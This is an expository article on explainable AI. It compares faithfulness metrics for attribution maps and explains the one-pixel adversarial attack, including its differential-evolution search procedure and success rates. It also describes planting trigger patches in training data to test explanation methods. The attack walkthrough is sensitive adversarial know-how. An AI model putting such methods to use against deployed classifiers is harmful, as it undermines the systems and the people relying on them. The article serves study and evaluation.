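# Faithful but useless explanations: faithfulness metrics, human understanding and the one-pixel attack

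## What is a faithful explanation, and what is an understandable one?

Explainable AI is the branch of machine learning that tries to account for the outputs of neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on millions of numbers set by training rather than by a programmer. In this field, an explanation is usually a picture or short statement showing what one output depended on. Researchers want explanations to be faithful, meaning accurate about the network, and understandable to people. An explanation can meet one of these demands and fail the other. Even an accurate and brief explanation can teach a person nothing, as happens with some explanations of image classifiers.

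An image classifier is a function from pixel values to class probabilities. *One Pixel Attack for Fooling Deep Neural Networks* (Su, Vargas and Sakurai, 2017) mostly uses pictures 32 pixels wide and 32 high. Each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value, so the network takes in 3,072 numbers. It outputs ten probabilities, one for each class (airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck), and the class with the highest probability is its answer. In a one-pixel attack, the attacker changes the colour of a single pixel to change that answer. In a rare case, Su and colleagues could get any of the nine wrong answers for a picture of a dog, including ship, each with close to 100% confidence.

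Suppose that altering the pixel in row 12, column 20 of a photograph changes a network's answer from "dog" to "ship". If someone asks why the network answered "ship", the reply "the pixel in row 12, column 20" is correct, because restoring that pixel's old colour and leaving the other 1,023 alone changes the answer back to "dog". But it doesn't help the person understand what separates ships from dogs for this network, why that pixel matters more than its neighbour, or what the network will answer for the next photograph.

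### Explanations as maps and as sets of pixels

The reply explains a single prediction. *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) calls this local interpretability. For example, a loan applicant may want to know why a bank refused their application. Global interpretability means knowing the patterns that hold across all of a system's outputs.

For image classifiers, most local explanations are attribution maps, which score each pixel by its importance to the output. The scores can be shown as a heat map by laying them over the picture in colour. *Explaining Explanations* (Gilpin, Bau and colleagues, 2018) describes two common ways to produce an attribution map. One is to cover up one part of the picture at a time, run the network again and record how much the output changes. A faster method, which requires access to the network's parameters,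 is to compute the gradient, which measures how steeply the output would change if each pixel changed a little.

*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) gives a notation that covers both maps and explanations that only select features. An input has $d$ features. An attribution is a vector $\phi \in \mathbb{R}^d$ with one score per feature. A selected set is some $R \subseteq \{1, \ldots, d\}$, without scores. Keeping the $k$ features with the highest scores turns a vector into a set. If the features are the 1,024 pixels of the dog picture, numbered row by row from the top left, the reply about row 12, column 20 names one pixel, the fewest a non-empty explanation can name. It is the set $R = \{372\}$, or a vector with 1,023 zeros and one nonzero entry.

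An explanation that names a single pixel would be wrong for most pictures. Zhang and Mcmillan (2025), in *Toward Faithfulness-guided Ensemble Interpretation of Neural Network*, point out that masking one pixel often has no meaningful effect on the output, so they measure the influence of groups of pixels. The altered dog picture is an exception because someone searched for a pixel that would change the output.

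### Four properties

Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation describes what the network's output depends on. Published definitions differ a little. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, want an explanation to reflect the model's "true reasoning process"; Shanklin and colleagues refer to its behaviour for a particular input. Behaviour is easier to work with, because anyone who can run the network can change the input and watch the output, but there is no written record of the reasoning to compare an explanation with. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a case study on breast MRI, sets a stricter standard for attribution maps, which should pick out every region that substantially influences the output and no other region. It is not obvious whether the single pixel meets that standard, since the output also depends on the rest of the picture.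 Shanklin and colleagues also show that any two of three established faithfulness measures can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders.

A list of every parameter and mathematical operation in a neural network is a faithful explanation under any definition, but it has none of the other properties that people want from an explanation. Gilpin and colleagues observe that this perfectly complete explanation is always available. They give the example of ResNet, a popular image classifier of the time, with about 50 million parameters and about 10 billion arithmetic operations per picture. A person who read one parameter a second, without sleeping, would finish the list in about nineteen months. Working through the operations for one picture at the same speed would take a little over three centuries. Seven years later, Zhang and Mcmillan make the same point about networks that can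 have billions of variables, where a reader can inspect any value but there are too many to make sense of.

Plausibility is how convincing an explanation looks to a person, whether or not it is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a text generator that learns from explanations written by people and then produces similar sentences about another model's decisions. Its training rewards sentences that sound right, but nothing ties them to what the other model computed. In medical imaging, a heat map that highlights the tumour is plausible, but *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains* (2026) rejects, in its title, the inference that the classifier therefore relies on the tumour. It cites Wallis and Buvat (2022), who found a "Clever Hans" effect in a widely used set of brain tumour scans. The effect is named after a horse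 that seemed to do sums but was watching its questioner. A classifier can similarly get the answer right from cues that have little to do with the tumour.

Jacovi and Goldberg think a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst kind when the stakes are legal, as when a judge reads a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and mistakes the accompanying explanation for the model's real grounds. They also argue that people cannot judge faithfulness by looking at an explanation, because anyone who needs one doesn't already understand the model and so has nothing to check it against. A study that asks people to rate explanations therefore measures plausibility. This argument holds for ordinary users but is slightly too strong, because an experimenter who plants a known flaw in the training data and confirms that the network picked it up does know part of what the output depends on.

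Understandability is how well a person can grasp an explanation's meaning. Doshi-Velez and Kim use it to define interpretability as the ability to present something "in understandable terms to a human". An explanation can be understandable without being believable, true or useful for prediction. One example is "The network answers 'ship' for photographs taken on a Tuesday".

Usefulness is how much an explanation improves a person's performance on a stated task. The definition has to include the task because an explanation can help with one task and not with another. Doshi-Velez and Kim sort evaluations by how much of the real situation they keep. In the most realistic, doctors diagnose patients with and without the explanation. The least realistic use a formula in place of people. In between, lay people do a simplified task, such as forward or counterfactual simulation. In forward simulation,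 a person sees an input and an explanation and must say what the model will output. In counterfactual simulation, the person also sees the output and must say what change to the input would produce a different one. The dog pixel is some help with the counterfactual task on its own picture, since the person at least knows where to make the change. It is useless in the sense that it doesn't help a person predict the network's answers to other pictures.

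Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, turn the prediction task into a number:

$$\text{Utility-}K = \frac{P\big(\psi^{(K)}(x) = f(x)\big)}{P\big(\psi^{(0)}(x) = f(x)\big)}$$

Here $f(x)$ is the classifier's answer for a new image $x$. $\psi^{(K)}(x)$ is the guess of a person who has studied $K$ earlier images with the classifier's answers and the explanations, and $\psi^{(0)}(x)$ is the guess of a person who has studied the same images and answers without the explanations. A score of 1 means the explanations made no difference. If people guess the classifier's answer 60% of the time without explanations and 75% of the time with them, the score is 1.25. The score doesn't depend on the image's correct label.

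It is easy to construct an explanation that is useful but not faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a heat map over the words of a text that highlights random content words when the system's output is correct and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users do better at their job because they trust the maps that look sensible and distrust the others, although the highlighted words had nothing to do with the system's decision. Colin and colleagues worry about a more direct version, in which the explanation merely encodes the network's answer, such as a red border for "ship" and a blue one for "dog". People who saw the border would predict the answer perfectly but learn nothing about how the network works. Colin and colleagues therefore don't show explanations with the new images.

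Some researchers prefer not to separate faithfulness from usefulness. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), which studies large language models' explanations of their own answers, calls an explanation faithful if it helps an observer predict the model's behaviour on related inputs. This definition provides a test that anyone can run, and prediction is much of what users want explanations for. It also makes a faithful but useless explanation nearly a contradiction. But faithfulness then depends on the observer as well as on the explanation. The parameter list would be faithful for a computer, which can run it, but not for a human, who cannot. Whether the dog pixel is faithful would also depend on which inputs count as related, because it helps an observer predict the model's behaviour on the same photograph with the old colour restored, but not on a photograph of another dog. Keeping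 the two terms separate lets us say that the pixel is a correct explanation but does not help.

### Why the best explanation should lie between the extremes

Colin and colleagues argue for a trade-off between completeness and understandability. The full list of a classifier's parameters contains all the information needed to predict its answer on any image, but no one can take it in. A rule of thumb, such as "it answers 'ship' when there is water in the picture", is easy to apply, but if it is false, the person using it will confidently predict the wrong answers. In both cases, the person gets no better at predicting the classifier. The most useful explanation should therefore lie somewhere between these extremes, with enough accurate information to make predictions but not too much to keep in mind.

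Jacovi and Goldberg argue that an explanation approximates the model, so it loses information and will disagree with the model on some inputs. They call strictly faithful interpretation a "unicorn" and ask for degrees of faithfulness, perhaps for one kind of task or one neighbourhood of similar inputs at a time. Gilpin and colleagues would test an explanation method across the whole range from most interpretable to most complete, rather than at a single point. This is partly for ethical reasons. They warn that human raters tend to prefer simple descriptions, so a developer who optimises for ratings may end up with a persuasive system instead of a transparent one, and they consider it unethical to win trust with a simplification whose limits the user cannot understand.

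This argument is convincing about the two ends of the scale, but it doesn't show where the best point between them lies, or that every point between them is any good. Colin and colleagues went on to test attribution maps on 1,150 people. The dog pixel also shows that the scale combines accuracy with completeness. Colin and colleagues describe the faithful extreme as an explanation that is both accurate and complete, as the parameter list is. The pixel is accurate about one picture but contains almost nothing. It is as short as a rule of thumb without being false, so it doesn't fit on a single scale from "complete but unreadable" to "readable but false".

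### Too much to take in, or too little to learn from

An explanation can therefore be faithful but useless in two ways. It can be too much to take in, like the parameter list, or it can be easy to grasp but uninformative, like the single pixel, from which a person learns only a pair of coordinates.

Gilpin and colleagues say an understandable description must be simple enough for a person and use a vocabulary meaningful to that person. The parameter list meets neither requirement, and the pixel meets only the first. Doshi-Velez and Kim make a similar distinction using "cognitive chunks", their term for the basic units of an explanation. They separate the number of chunks from their form, which can be raw features or something with a meaning of its own, such as "chair" for a collection of pixels. A one-pixel explanation has the fewest chunks possible, but a raw pixel is about the least helpful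 form a chunk can take.

Larger attribution maps share some of this weakness. Colin and colleagues note that a map shows where the evidence lies but not what about that place drives the decision. A heat map on an animal's ear does not show whether the network responds to a pointed tip or to a broad base. *Sparks of Explainability* (Fel, 2024), a doctoral thesis that builds on the same work, gives this gap as one of two candidate reasons why attribution maps helped real users little in complex cases. A person can at least guess which feature of an ear matters, because people know the shapes of ears. A pixel has only a position and a colour, and a person could not recognise a connection between either of these and ships.

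The two failures need different remedies. The parameter list would be more useful if someone could summarise it accurately. The pixel leaves nothing to summarise, and to learn from it a person would also need to know why that colour in that place changes the output, and on which other pictures it would do the same. A quality score that rewarded only brevity would rate the pixel as nearly perfect.

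## How do faithfulness metrics score an explanation?

A faithfulness metric is a formula for scoring how well an explanation matches a network's behaviour. To compute most of these metrics, researchers alter the pixels that the explanation marks as important, run the network again and measure how much the output changes. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy of attribution methods, notes that researchers measure faithfulness in several ways that are not equivalent. The choice of metric can determine which explanation scores highest.

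### Deletion and insertion

Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, introduced the two most popular metrics for attribution maps. To compute the deletion score:

1. Rank the pixels by their scores in the map.
2. Record the probability that the network gives to its answer on the intact picture.
3. Set the highest-ranked pixels to a baseline value, here zero, and record the probability again.
4. Repeat with the next pixels in the ranking until none are left.
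5. Plot the probability against the fraction of pixels removed and take the area under the curve.

If $p_i$ is the probability after $i$ of $n$ steps, the usual trapezoid rule gives

$$\text{Deletion} = \frac{1}{n}\left(\frac{p_0 + p_n}{2} + \sum_{i=1}^{n-1} p_i\right)$$

A low deletion score is good, because it means the probability fell sharply early on. Insertion instead starts from a picture without detail and restores the original pixels, most important first, so a high score is good. Petsiuk and colleagues started from a heavily blurred copy of the picture because they worried that the network might classify an oval region on a plain canvas as a balloon. Some later work starts from a blank image. For deletion, Petsiuk and colleagues kept the constant value, since a good classifier can often fill in a small blurred patch from its surroundings.

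Suppose a photograph of two ships is divided into four patches: left hull, left funnel, right hull and right funnel. The network gives "ship" a probability of 0.9 whenever both patches of at least one ship are visible, and 0.1 otherwise. Two maps give different explanations of the network's answer. The one-ship map ranks the patches in the order left hull, left funnel, right hull, right funnel. The two-hull map ranks them left hull, right hull, left funnel, right funnel.

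| Probability of "ship" after this many steps | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion, one-ship map | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.60 |
| Deletion, two-hull map | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.40 |
| Insertion, one-ship map | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.60 |
| Insertion, two-hull map | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.40 |

The two-hull map scores better on deletion, and the one-ship map scores better on insertion. Deletion tests whether the marked pixels are necessary, and the network can't recognize a ship once both hulls are removed. Insertion tests whether they are sufficient, and one complete ship is enough. Neither map is wrong about the network. Some researchers subtract the deletion score from the insertion score to get a single number, which here is zero for both maps.

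*Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) found a similar split in real maps, with sharper maps scoring better on deletion and more spread-out maps scoring better on insertion. *Look at the Variance! Efficient Black-box Explanations with Sobol-based Sensitivity Analysis* (2021) adds that the first few steps largely determine both scores.

The differences between methods can also be small. RISE, Petsiuk and colleagues' own method for making maps, covers a picture with thousands of random masks and gives high scores to pixels that tend to be visible when the class probability is high. On photographs from ImageNet, a large labelled collection, RISE's maps of a ResNet scored 0.108 on deletion and 0.727 on insertion. Grad-CAM, which uses gradients inside the network, scored 0.123 and 0.677.

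### Other ways to remove and restore

The minimum-subset metric is the smallest number of pixels whose removal changes the network's answer. Like deletion, it tests necessity. In practice, researchers remove pixels in the order given by the map, so the result is an upper limit on the true minimum. The answer changes after two patches are removed with the two-hull map and after three with the one-ship map. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (Møller, Ibragimov and Igel, 2026) compared three methods this way on a ResNet. On average, the answer changed after 17% of the input was set to zero with the paper's own method, 24% with RISE and 31% with integrated gradients, which adds up gradients along a path from a blank input to the real one.

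For text classifiers, DeYoung and colleagues introduced comprehensiveness and sufficiency in 2020. Zhou and Shah (2022), in *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics*, write them as averages over every possible number of words. Let $x$ be a text of $L$ words and $f(x)$ the probability of the network's answer. Let $x_{-l}$ be the text without its $l$ most important words, and $x_{+l}$ the text with only those words. Then

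$$\text{Comprehensiveness} = \frac{1}{L+1}\sum_{l=0}^{L}\big(f(x) - f(x_{-l})\big)$$

$$\text{Sufficiency} = \frac{1}{L+1}\sum_{l=0}^{L}\big(f(x) - f(x_{+l})\big)$$

Since $f(x)$ doesn't change with $l$, comprehensiveness is $f(x)$ minus the average height of a deletion curve, and sufficiency is $f(x)$ minus the average height of an insertion curve. Comprehensiveness therefore tests whether the chosen words are necessary, and higher is better. Sufficiency tests whether they are enough on their own, and lower is better because a small gap means they nearly restore the original output. If the four patches were words, the one-ship map would score 0.32 on both metrics and the two-hull map 0.48 on both, so each map would again win on one metric.

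Papers compute faithfulness metrics differently, so a reader comparing scores across papers has to check which version each one used. *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (2021) computes sufficiency with 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of the words kept, and averages the four results. *On the Faithfulness of Vision Transformer Explanations* (Wu, Kang and colleagues, 2024) uses the name "comprehensiveness" for a metric that removes the least important pixels first and for which lower scores are better.

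### Testing the weights, and retraining the network

The metrics so far use only the order of the scores, a property Zhou and Shah call value-agnostic. A map that gives four patches the scores 4, 3, 2 and 1 does exactly as well as one that gives them 1,000, 3, 2 and 1, although the second map makes the first patch look far more important than the others.

Infidelity, which Yeh and colleagues introduced in 2019 in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, does use the sizes of the scores. It treats the map $\phi$ as a set of predictions about how much the output will fall when the input changes:

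$$\text{Infidelity} = \mathbb{E}_{I}\left[\Big(I^{\top}\phi - \big(f(x) - f(x - I)\big)\Big)^2\right]$$

Here $I$ is a random change that the tester subtracts from the input, $I^{\top}\phi$ is the fall that the map predicts, and $f(x) - f(x-I)$ is the actual fall. Lower infidelity is better. In the picture of two ships, let each patch count as 1 when visible and 0 when covered, and suppose a map gives each hull a score of 0.4 and each funnel zero. If the tester covers both hulls, the map correctly predicts a fall of 0.8. If the tester covers only the left hull, the map predicts a fall of 0.4, but the probability doesn't change because the right ship is still complete. The squared errors are 0 and 0.16, so infidelity over these two tests is 0.08. Doubling every score in the map would raise it to 0.64 but leave the deletion score unchanged. Infidelity therefore tests whether the scores match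 the size of the fall. If the tester also covered the right hull alone, no fixed pair of hull scores could be right in all three tests, because the effect of covering one hull depends on whether the other is visible.

Hooker and colleagues took a different approach in 2019, called remove-and-retrain. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics* (Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues, 2019) describes the procedure. The tester makes a map for every training picture, alters the pixels the maps mark as most relevant, and trains a new network of the same design on the altered pictures. If the maps found the right pixels, the new network should be much less accurate. Retraining avoids testing a network on altered pictures unlike those it trained on. But it tests whether the marked pixels are necessary for learning the task, not whether they were necessary for the original network's answer. If a map correctly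 marks the only ship the original network used, the new network may learn to use the other ship and remain accurate. The procedure also requires a lot of computing, and it scores a method across a whole dataset, so it can't score a single map.

### No term for the reader

All of these metrics except remove-and-retrain can be written as $m(f, x, \phi, b)$, where $f$ is the network, $x$ the input, $\phi$ the explanation and $b$ the rule for altering the input. None of these variables represents a person, what the person knows, or what the person can do after seeing the explanation. Remove-and-retrain also uses the training data and a second network, but it has no variable for a person either.

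The deletion score does not depend on whether a person can understand the explanation. Suppose someone scrambles the pixels of every picture according to one fixed rule and adds a first step to the network that puts them back in order. The network gives the same answers as before. If they scramble the map by the same rule, the deletion score also stays the same, because the test sets the same pixels to zero in the same order. But a person now sees only coloured dots, some of them highlighted.

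Petsiuk and colleagues deliberately left human judgement out of their metrics. In their example, a network answers "car" because the picture contains a road. If people draw a box around the car and the tester checks whether the map falls inside it, a map that correctly highlights the road fails. Judging maps this way would confuse faithfulness with plausibility, a mistake the formulas avoid. Whether a good score also predicts that an explanation will help people is an empirical question.

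### What counts as removing a pixel?

A network needs a value for every pixel, so deleting a pixel means replacing its value with another, called a baseline. A baseline of zero may mean black or grey, depending on how the programmer scales the input, and either colour can be evidence for a class. In *Back to the Baseline* (2025; manuscript dated June 2024), Picard, Boissin and colleagues filled whole images with baseline values and found that networks still confidently predicted particular classes for most of them. They also computed deletion scores for more than 15 attribution methods on a ResNet, using over 2,000 pictures and a range of baselines, including constant colours, random noise and shuffled pixels. The ranking of the methods changed heavily with the baseline, both on the ResNet and on a vision transformer, a newer type of network that processes a picture as a sequence of patches.

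The problem appears even in a linear model, whose workings are fully known. Suppose a model has two pixels and the output $3x_1 + x_2$, with $x_1 = 0.1$ and $x_2 = 0.9$. Setting the first pixel to zero changes the output by 0.3, and setting the second to zero changes it by 0.9, so the second pixel looks more important. If the tester instead adds random noise between 0 and 1, the first pixel changes the output by 1.5 on average and the second by 0.5, so the first looks more important. Picard and colleagues prove a general version of this for linear models. With a zero baseline, multiplying each gradient by the pixel's value is among the methods with the best deletion scores. With added noise, the best methods use the gradient without the pixel's value. The two baselines measure different properties of the model, and both rankings are correct.

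Altered pictures may also be unlike anything in the training data, in which case a fall in probability may reflect the picture's strangeness rather than the loss of evidence. Picard and colleagues measured strangeness as the distance, in the network's internal representation, between each altered picture and the nearest training picture. On average, about 80% of the insertion score came from pictures well outside the training data. They argue that insertion mostly measures how quickly a map makes the altered pictures resemble the training data, although insertion rankings had seemed reassuringly stable across baselines. Deletion starts from the real picture, and most of its score comes from more normal pictures. *Making Sense of Dependence* gives the same reason for preferring deletion.

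Filling the gap with realistic content creates another problem. Suppose a network recognises huskies by the snow behind them. If a map correctly marks the snow, the tester removes it, but an image generator will probably fill the hole with more snow. The network can then still recognise the husky, so the correct map gets a bad score. Among the existing baselines that Picard and colleagues tried, those that removed more information also produced stranger pictures. They propose using a baseline image that produces zero activity just before the network's final layer. This improves the trade-off, but the tester must compute a new baseline for every network.

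Work from 2026 tends to use several baselines instead of defending one. *Learn to Rank* (2026) averages its scores over black, mean-coloured and blurred references. Møller and colleagues compared noise, zero and blur on the ConvNeXt network. Their own method's score fell from 0.466 with zero to 0.261 with blur, but the method stayed ahead of RISE and integrated gradients with all three baselines. This is somewhat reassuring, although three widely separated methods can keep their order more easily than fifteen. *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains* treats such scores as complementary evidence of what a model relies on, not as definitive measures of an explanation's quality. Other metrics search for the worst-case change to a pixel instead of fixing a baseline in advance.

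The text metrics have a related problem, which *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) describes for large language models. Different attribution methods cause the test to remove different amounts of information, so a method can lose points even if it has found the right words. The paper proposes adjusting for the expected information loss before comparing methods.

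### Metrics that disagree, and random maps that do well

Tomsett and colleagues borrowed a standard from psychological testing, where a test must give consistent results before anyone can claim it measures what it should. They trained one network on 32-by-32-pixel pictures from the ten classes used by Su and colleagues, and compared four attribution methods with an edge detector, which traces outlines without using the network. When they removed the most important pixels first, the best method depended on whether they replaced pixels with the average colour or with random colours. When they removed the least important pixels first, the edge detector was among the best. It gives low scores to large areas of flat colour, and replacing those areas with the average colour destroys little information.

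Tomsett and colleagues also checked whether a metric ranked the methods in the same order from picture to picture. On a scale where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means chance, no metric scored above 0.48, and researchers often consider anything under 0.65 unreliable. The method with the best average score may therefore not give the best map for a particular picture. They tested only one network and say their results show what can happen but may not hold in every case.

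In 2024, Wu and colleagues gave pixels random scores and evaluated these maps alongside ten established methods on three vision transformers. On several common metrics, the random maps did about as well as some advanced methods, and better than others. In one example, removing the top 30% of pixels collapsed the network's confidence whether the ranking came from an explanation method or was random. Removing more pixels changed little, so all three maps in the example got high scores.

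Their alternative, the Salience-guided Faithfulness Coefficient or SaCo, removes groups of pixels separately instead of cumulatively. The tester sorts the pixels into groups $G_1, \ldots, G_K$ from most to least important, replaces one group at a time with the picture's average colour, and records how far the class probability falls. Let $s(G_i)$ be the sum of the map's scores in group $i$. Then

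$$\text{SaCo} = \frac{\sum_{i<j} c_{ij}\,\big(s(G_i) - s(G_j)\big)}{\sum_{i<j} \big|s(G_i) - s(G_j)\big|}$$

where $c_{ij}$ is $+1$ if removing $G_i$ lowers the probability at least as much as removing $G_j$, and $-1$ otherwise. Suppose three groups have total scores of 6, 3 and 1, and removing them lowers the probability by 0.5, 0.1 and 0.2. The first group is correctly ahead of the other two, which adds 3 and 5. The second and third are in the wrong order, which subtracts 2. The result is $(3 + 5 - 2)/10 = 0.6$. SaCo thus tests whether the groups are individually influential and, more loosely than infidelity, whether the weights are proportionate. Random maps score close to zero on average, as they should.

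One weakness of SaCo is that its ranking of methods can change with the number of groups. In Wu and colleagues' tests, ATTCAT came sixth of ten methods with five groups but second with 20. SaCo can also give misleading scores when evidence is redundant. In the picture of two ships, covering any single patch changes nothing, so every comparison is a tie. The formula counts ties as successes, so any map with unequal scores gets a perfect 1. Exact ties are rare in real networks, but when each group has almost no effect by itself, tiny differences will determine the score. Wu and colleagues also note that SaCo correlates only weakly with the older metrics, at about 0.2, and conclude that it may measure something the older metrics don't. That is possible, but a low correlation can't show which metric is right.

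### Looking for planted triggers

Another way to test an explanation is to create a network for which part of the right answer is known. A researcher adds a small patch, called a trigger, to some training pictures and gives them all the same wrong label. The network learns to give that label whenever a picture contains the patch, so a good attribution map should highlight the patch. Casper and colleagues tested 16 attribution methods this way in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* (2023), measuring the distance between each map and the trigger's true location. An all-zero map, which contains no information, scored better than most of the methods.

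The reason is partly arithmetic. Suppose the trigger covers 1% of the picture, and the true map is 1 on the trigger and 0 elsewhere. If the distance is the average absolute difference per pixel, the empty map is wrong by 1 on 1% of the pixels, so its distance is 0.01. A map that scores the whole trigger 1 but every other pixel 0.05 has a distance of about 0.05. It is five times worse by this measure, although anyone looking at it could see the trigger immediately. The smaller the trigger, the smaller the penalty for missing it and the larger the area where noise is penalized. The result shows that most methods produced a lot of stray attribution, but not that an empty map is a better guide to the network.

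Zhou and Shah used a measure that avoids this problem. They planted words in film reviews, trained a classifier that had to rely on those words, and calculated what fraction of the top-ranked words were planted. Small scores on other words don't lower the result if the planted words still rank highest, and a map that ranks no words gets no credit.

### Explanations built to score well

Since most of these metrics need only the network, the input and the explanation, a computer can search for the explanation that scores best. Zhou and Shah did this for comprehensiveness and sufficiency with a beam search, which builds a ranking one word at a time and keeps the most promising partial rankings at each step. In 2022 they tested it on a classifier that labels film reviews as positive or negative, alongside five established methods. The best of the five was LIME, which fits a simple linear model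 to the network's behaviour near one input. The search beat LIME on both comprehensiveness (0.740 against 0.682) and sufficiency (0.020 against 0.033, where lower is better), and was slightly faster. Zhou and Shah ask why anyone would use a method that does not optimise these metrics if they really define a good explanation.

Optimising for a metric can make it a less reliable measure, but Zhou and Shah found little sign that the search was choosing words whose removal affects the network's output only in one odd combination. The search also did best on a metric it had not optimised, the fraction of words one must remove to change the answer, at 25.2% against 28.1% for LIME. When Zhou and Shah randomly disturbed its rankings, its scores fell a little faster than those of other methods but generally stayed competitive. In tests with planted words, the search found short additions perfectly,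 as did several other methods, but when the classifier relied on small substitutions such as "the" for "a", only about 60% of its top-ranked words were the right ones.

For images, Møller and colleagues train a second network to produce maps that maximise the area under the insertion curve. Averaged over four classifiers, their maps had a combined insertion-minus-deletion score of 0.494, against 0.422 for RISE, and took about 0.004 seconds each, against nearly 13. On one of the four, an older network called VGG16, the method came only fifth. Møller and colleagues say that, to their knowledge, nobody had optimised these curves directly before, but this overlooks Zhou and Shah's work on the equivalent text metrics. They also derive deletion as the mirror image of insertion. This works because their formula removes the least important pixels first, but it fails for the order that Petsiuk and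 colleagues used, as the picture of two ships shows. *Explanation-based Training with Differentiable Insertion/Deletion Metric-aware Regularizers* (2023) goes further and trains the classifier itself so that its explanations score better.

None of these searches rewards an explanation for being understandable. Zhou and Shah's highlighted words look sensible because words like "stupid" and "ugly" do drive the classifier and readers know what they mean. If a network is driven by features that mean nothing to people, the same search will find them just as readily and score them just as highly. Zhou and Shah propose judging explanations by "demonstrable utility", meaning their usefulness in practical tasks such as spotting a spurious correlation.

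## How can one changed pixel change a network's answer?

Most attacks on image classifiers change every pixel by an amount too small to notice. *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (Akhtar and Mian, 2018) describes a well-known example, the fast gradient sign method. The attacker computes the gradient of the network's error, then moves every pixel value by the same small amount in whichever direction increases the error. Su and colleagues instead let the attacker change only one pixel, but to any colour.

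Let $x$ be the picture, $e$ the change, and $f_{adv}(x+e)$ the probability that the network then gives to a chosen wrong class. The attacker's problem is

$$\max_{e}\; f_{adv}(x+e) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|e\|_0 \le d$$

where $\|e\|_0$ counts the altered pixels and $d = 1$. Su and colleagues print "$< d$", which would allow no change at all when $d$ is 1. Vargas and Su (2019), in *Understanding the One-pixel Attack*, print the constraint correctly. This is the targeted form of the attack, in which only one particular wrong answer, such as "ship", will do. In the untargeted form any wrong answer counts, so the attacker can simply minimise the probability of the right class. If the answer changes, the altered pixel is a contrastive set with one member.

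Each of the 1,024 pixels in a small picture can take about 16.8 million colours. That makes roughly 17 billion ways to change a single pixel, far too many to try one by one.

### Searching by differential evolution

Su and colleagues used differential evolution, a general method for finding good solutions by repeatedly combining existing ones. Each candidate solution consists of five numbers: two coordinates for the pixel and three values for its new colour. For a targeted attack on a small picture, the search works as follows:

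1. Create 400 candidates with random positions and random colours.
2. Apply each candidate to the original picture, run the network and record the probability of the target class.
3. Create 400 new candidates, called children, by combining existing ones.
4. Compare each child with the one existing candidate assigned to it as its parent, and keep whichever gives the higher probability.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 for at most 100 rounds, stopping early if the probability of the target class passes 50%.

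The formula for making a child is

$$x_i(g+1) = x_{r_1}(g) + F\big(x_{r_2}(g) - x_{r_3}(g)\big)$$

where $g$ is the number of the round, $r_1$, $r_2$ and $r_3$ pick three different candidates at random, and $F$ is 0.5. Su and colleagues print a plus sign inside the brackets, although they call the formula the usual one. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *A Review of Adversarial Attacks in Computer Vision*, give it with a minus sign, which must be what Su and colleagues meant. Suppose the three candidates are in rows 10, 14 and 12. With the minus sign the child is in row 11, but with the plus sign it is in row 23. On average, the plus sign would double every coordinate, so candidates from the middle of the picture would produce children at its edge. The minus sign also adjusts the size of the steps. While the candidates are scattered, their differences are large and the search covers a lot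 of ground. As they gather around a promising pixel, the differences shrink and the search becomes finer.

The attacker needs only the network's class probabilities as feedback. The network's answer alone wouldn't be enough, because it wouldn't distinguish a nearly successful change from a useless one. The search uses neither gradients nor the network's parameters, so it also works on networks whose gradients can't be computed. But it is slow. On the three small-picture networks, Su and colleagues needed between 12,400 and 20,000 runs of the network, on average, to produce a successful picture. *A Comprehensive Review of One-Pixel Attack* (Morshed, Islam and colleagues, 2026) cites a later method, RISOPA, that is 57 times as fast but requires partial access to the network.

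### How often the attack succeeds

In 2017, Su and colleagues attacked three networks trained on CIFAR-10, the standard collection of small pictures in ten classes. The table gives the percentage of pictures for which they could change the answer to at least one wrong class.

| Pictures and search method | All-convolutional network | Network in Network | VGG16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaggle version, differential evolution | 68.71% | 72.85% | 63.53% |
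| Kaggle version, random search | 49.70% | 41.72% | 15.57% |
| Original version, differential evolution | 22.60% | 35.20% | 31.40% |

The high figures in the first row need several qualifications. For each network, Su and colleagues drew 500 pictures from a test set distributed by Kaggle, a website for machine-learning competitions. The set includes rotated, clipped and blurred pictures and some with random bad pixels. The 500 included pictures that the network already misclassified. Such pictures probably lie close to a boundary between classes, which would make the network's answer easier to change. The researchers also made nine attempts on every picture, one for each wrong class, and counted the picture as a success if any attempt worked. A single targeted attack succeeded only 17% to 23% of the time.

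On the original test set, Su and colleagues attacked only correctly classified pictures, and the success rates fell to between a quarter and a third. A single targeted attack worked 4% to 6% of the time. They suggest the rates fell because the networks were more accurate and more confident on these cleaner pictures. But they also slightly altered two of the network designs and used a smaller search for the targeted attacks, so comparing the two sets of results doesn't isolate the effect of the pictures. VGG16 was the hardest network to attack on the Kaggle pictures, whereas the all-convolutional network was the hardest on the originals. The lower figures are the better measure of how often one pixel can spoil a correct answer on an ordinary picture.

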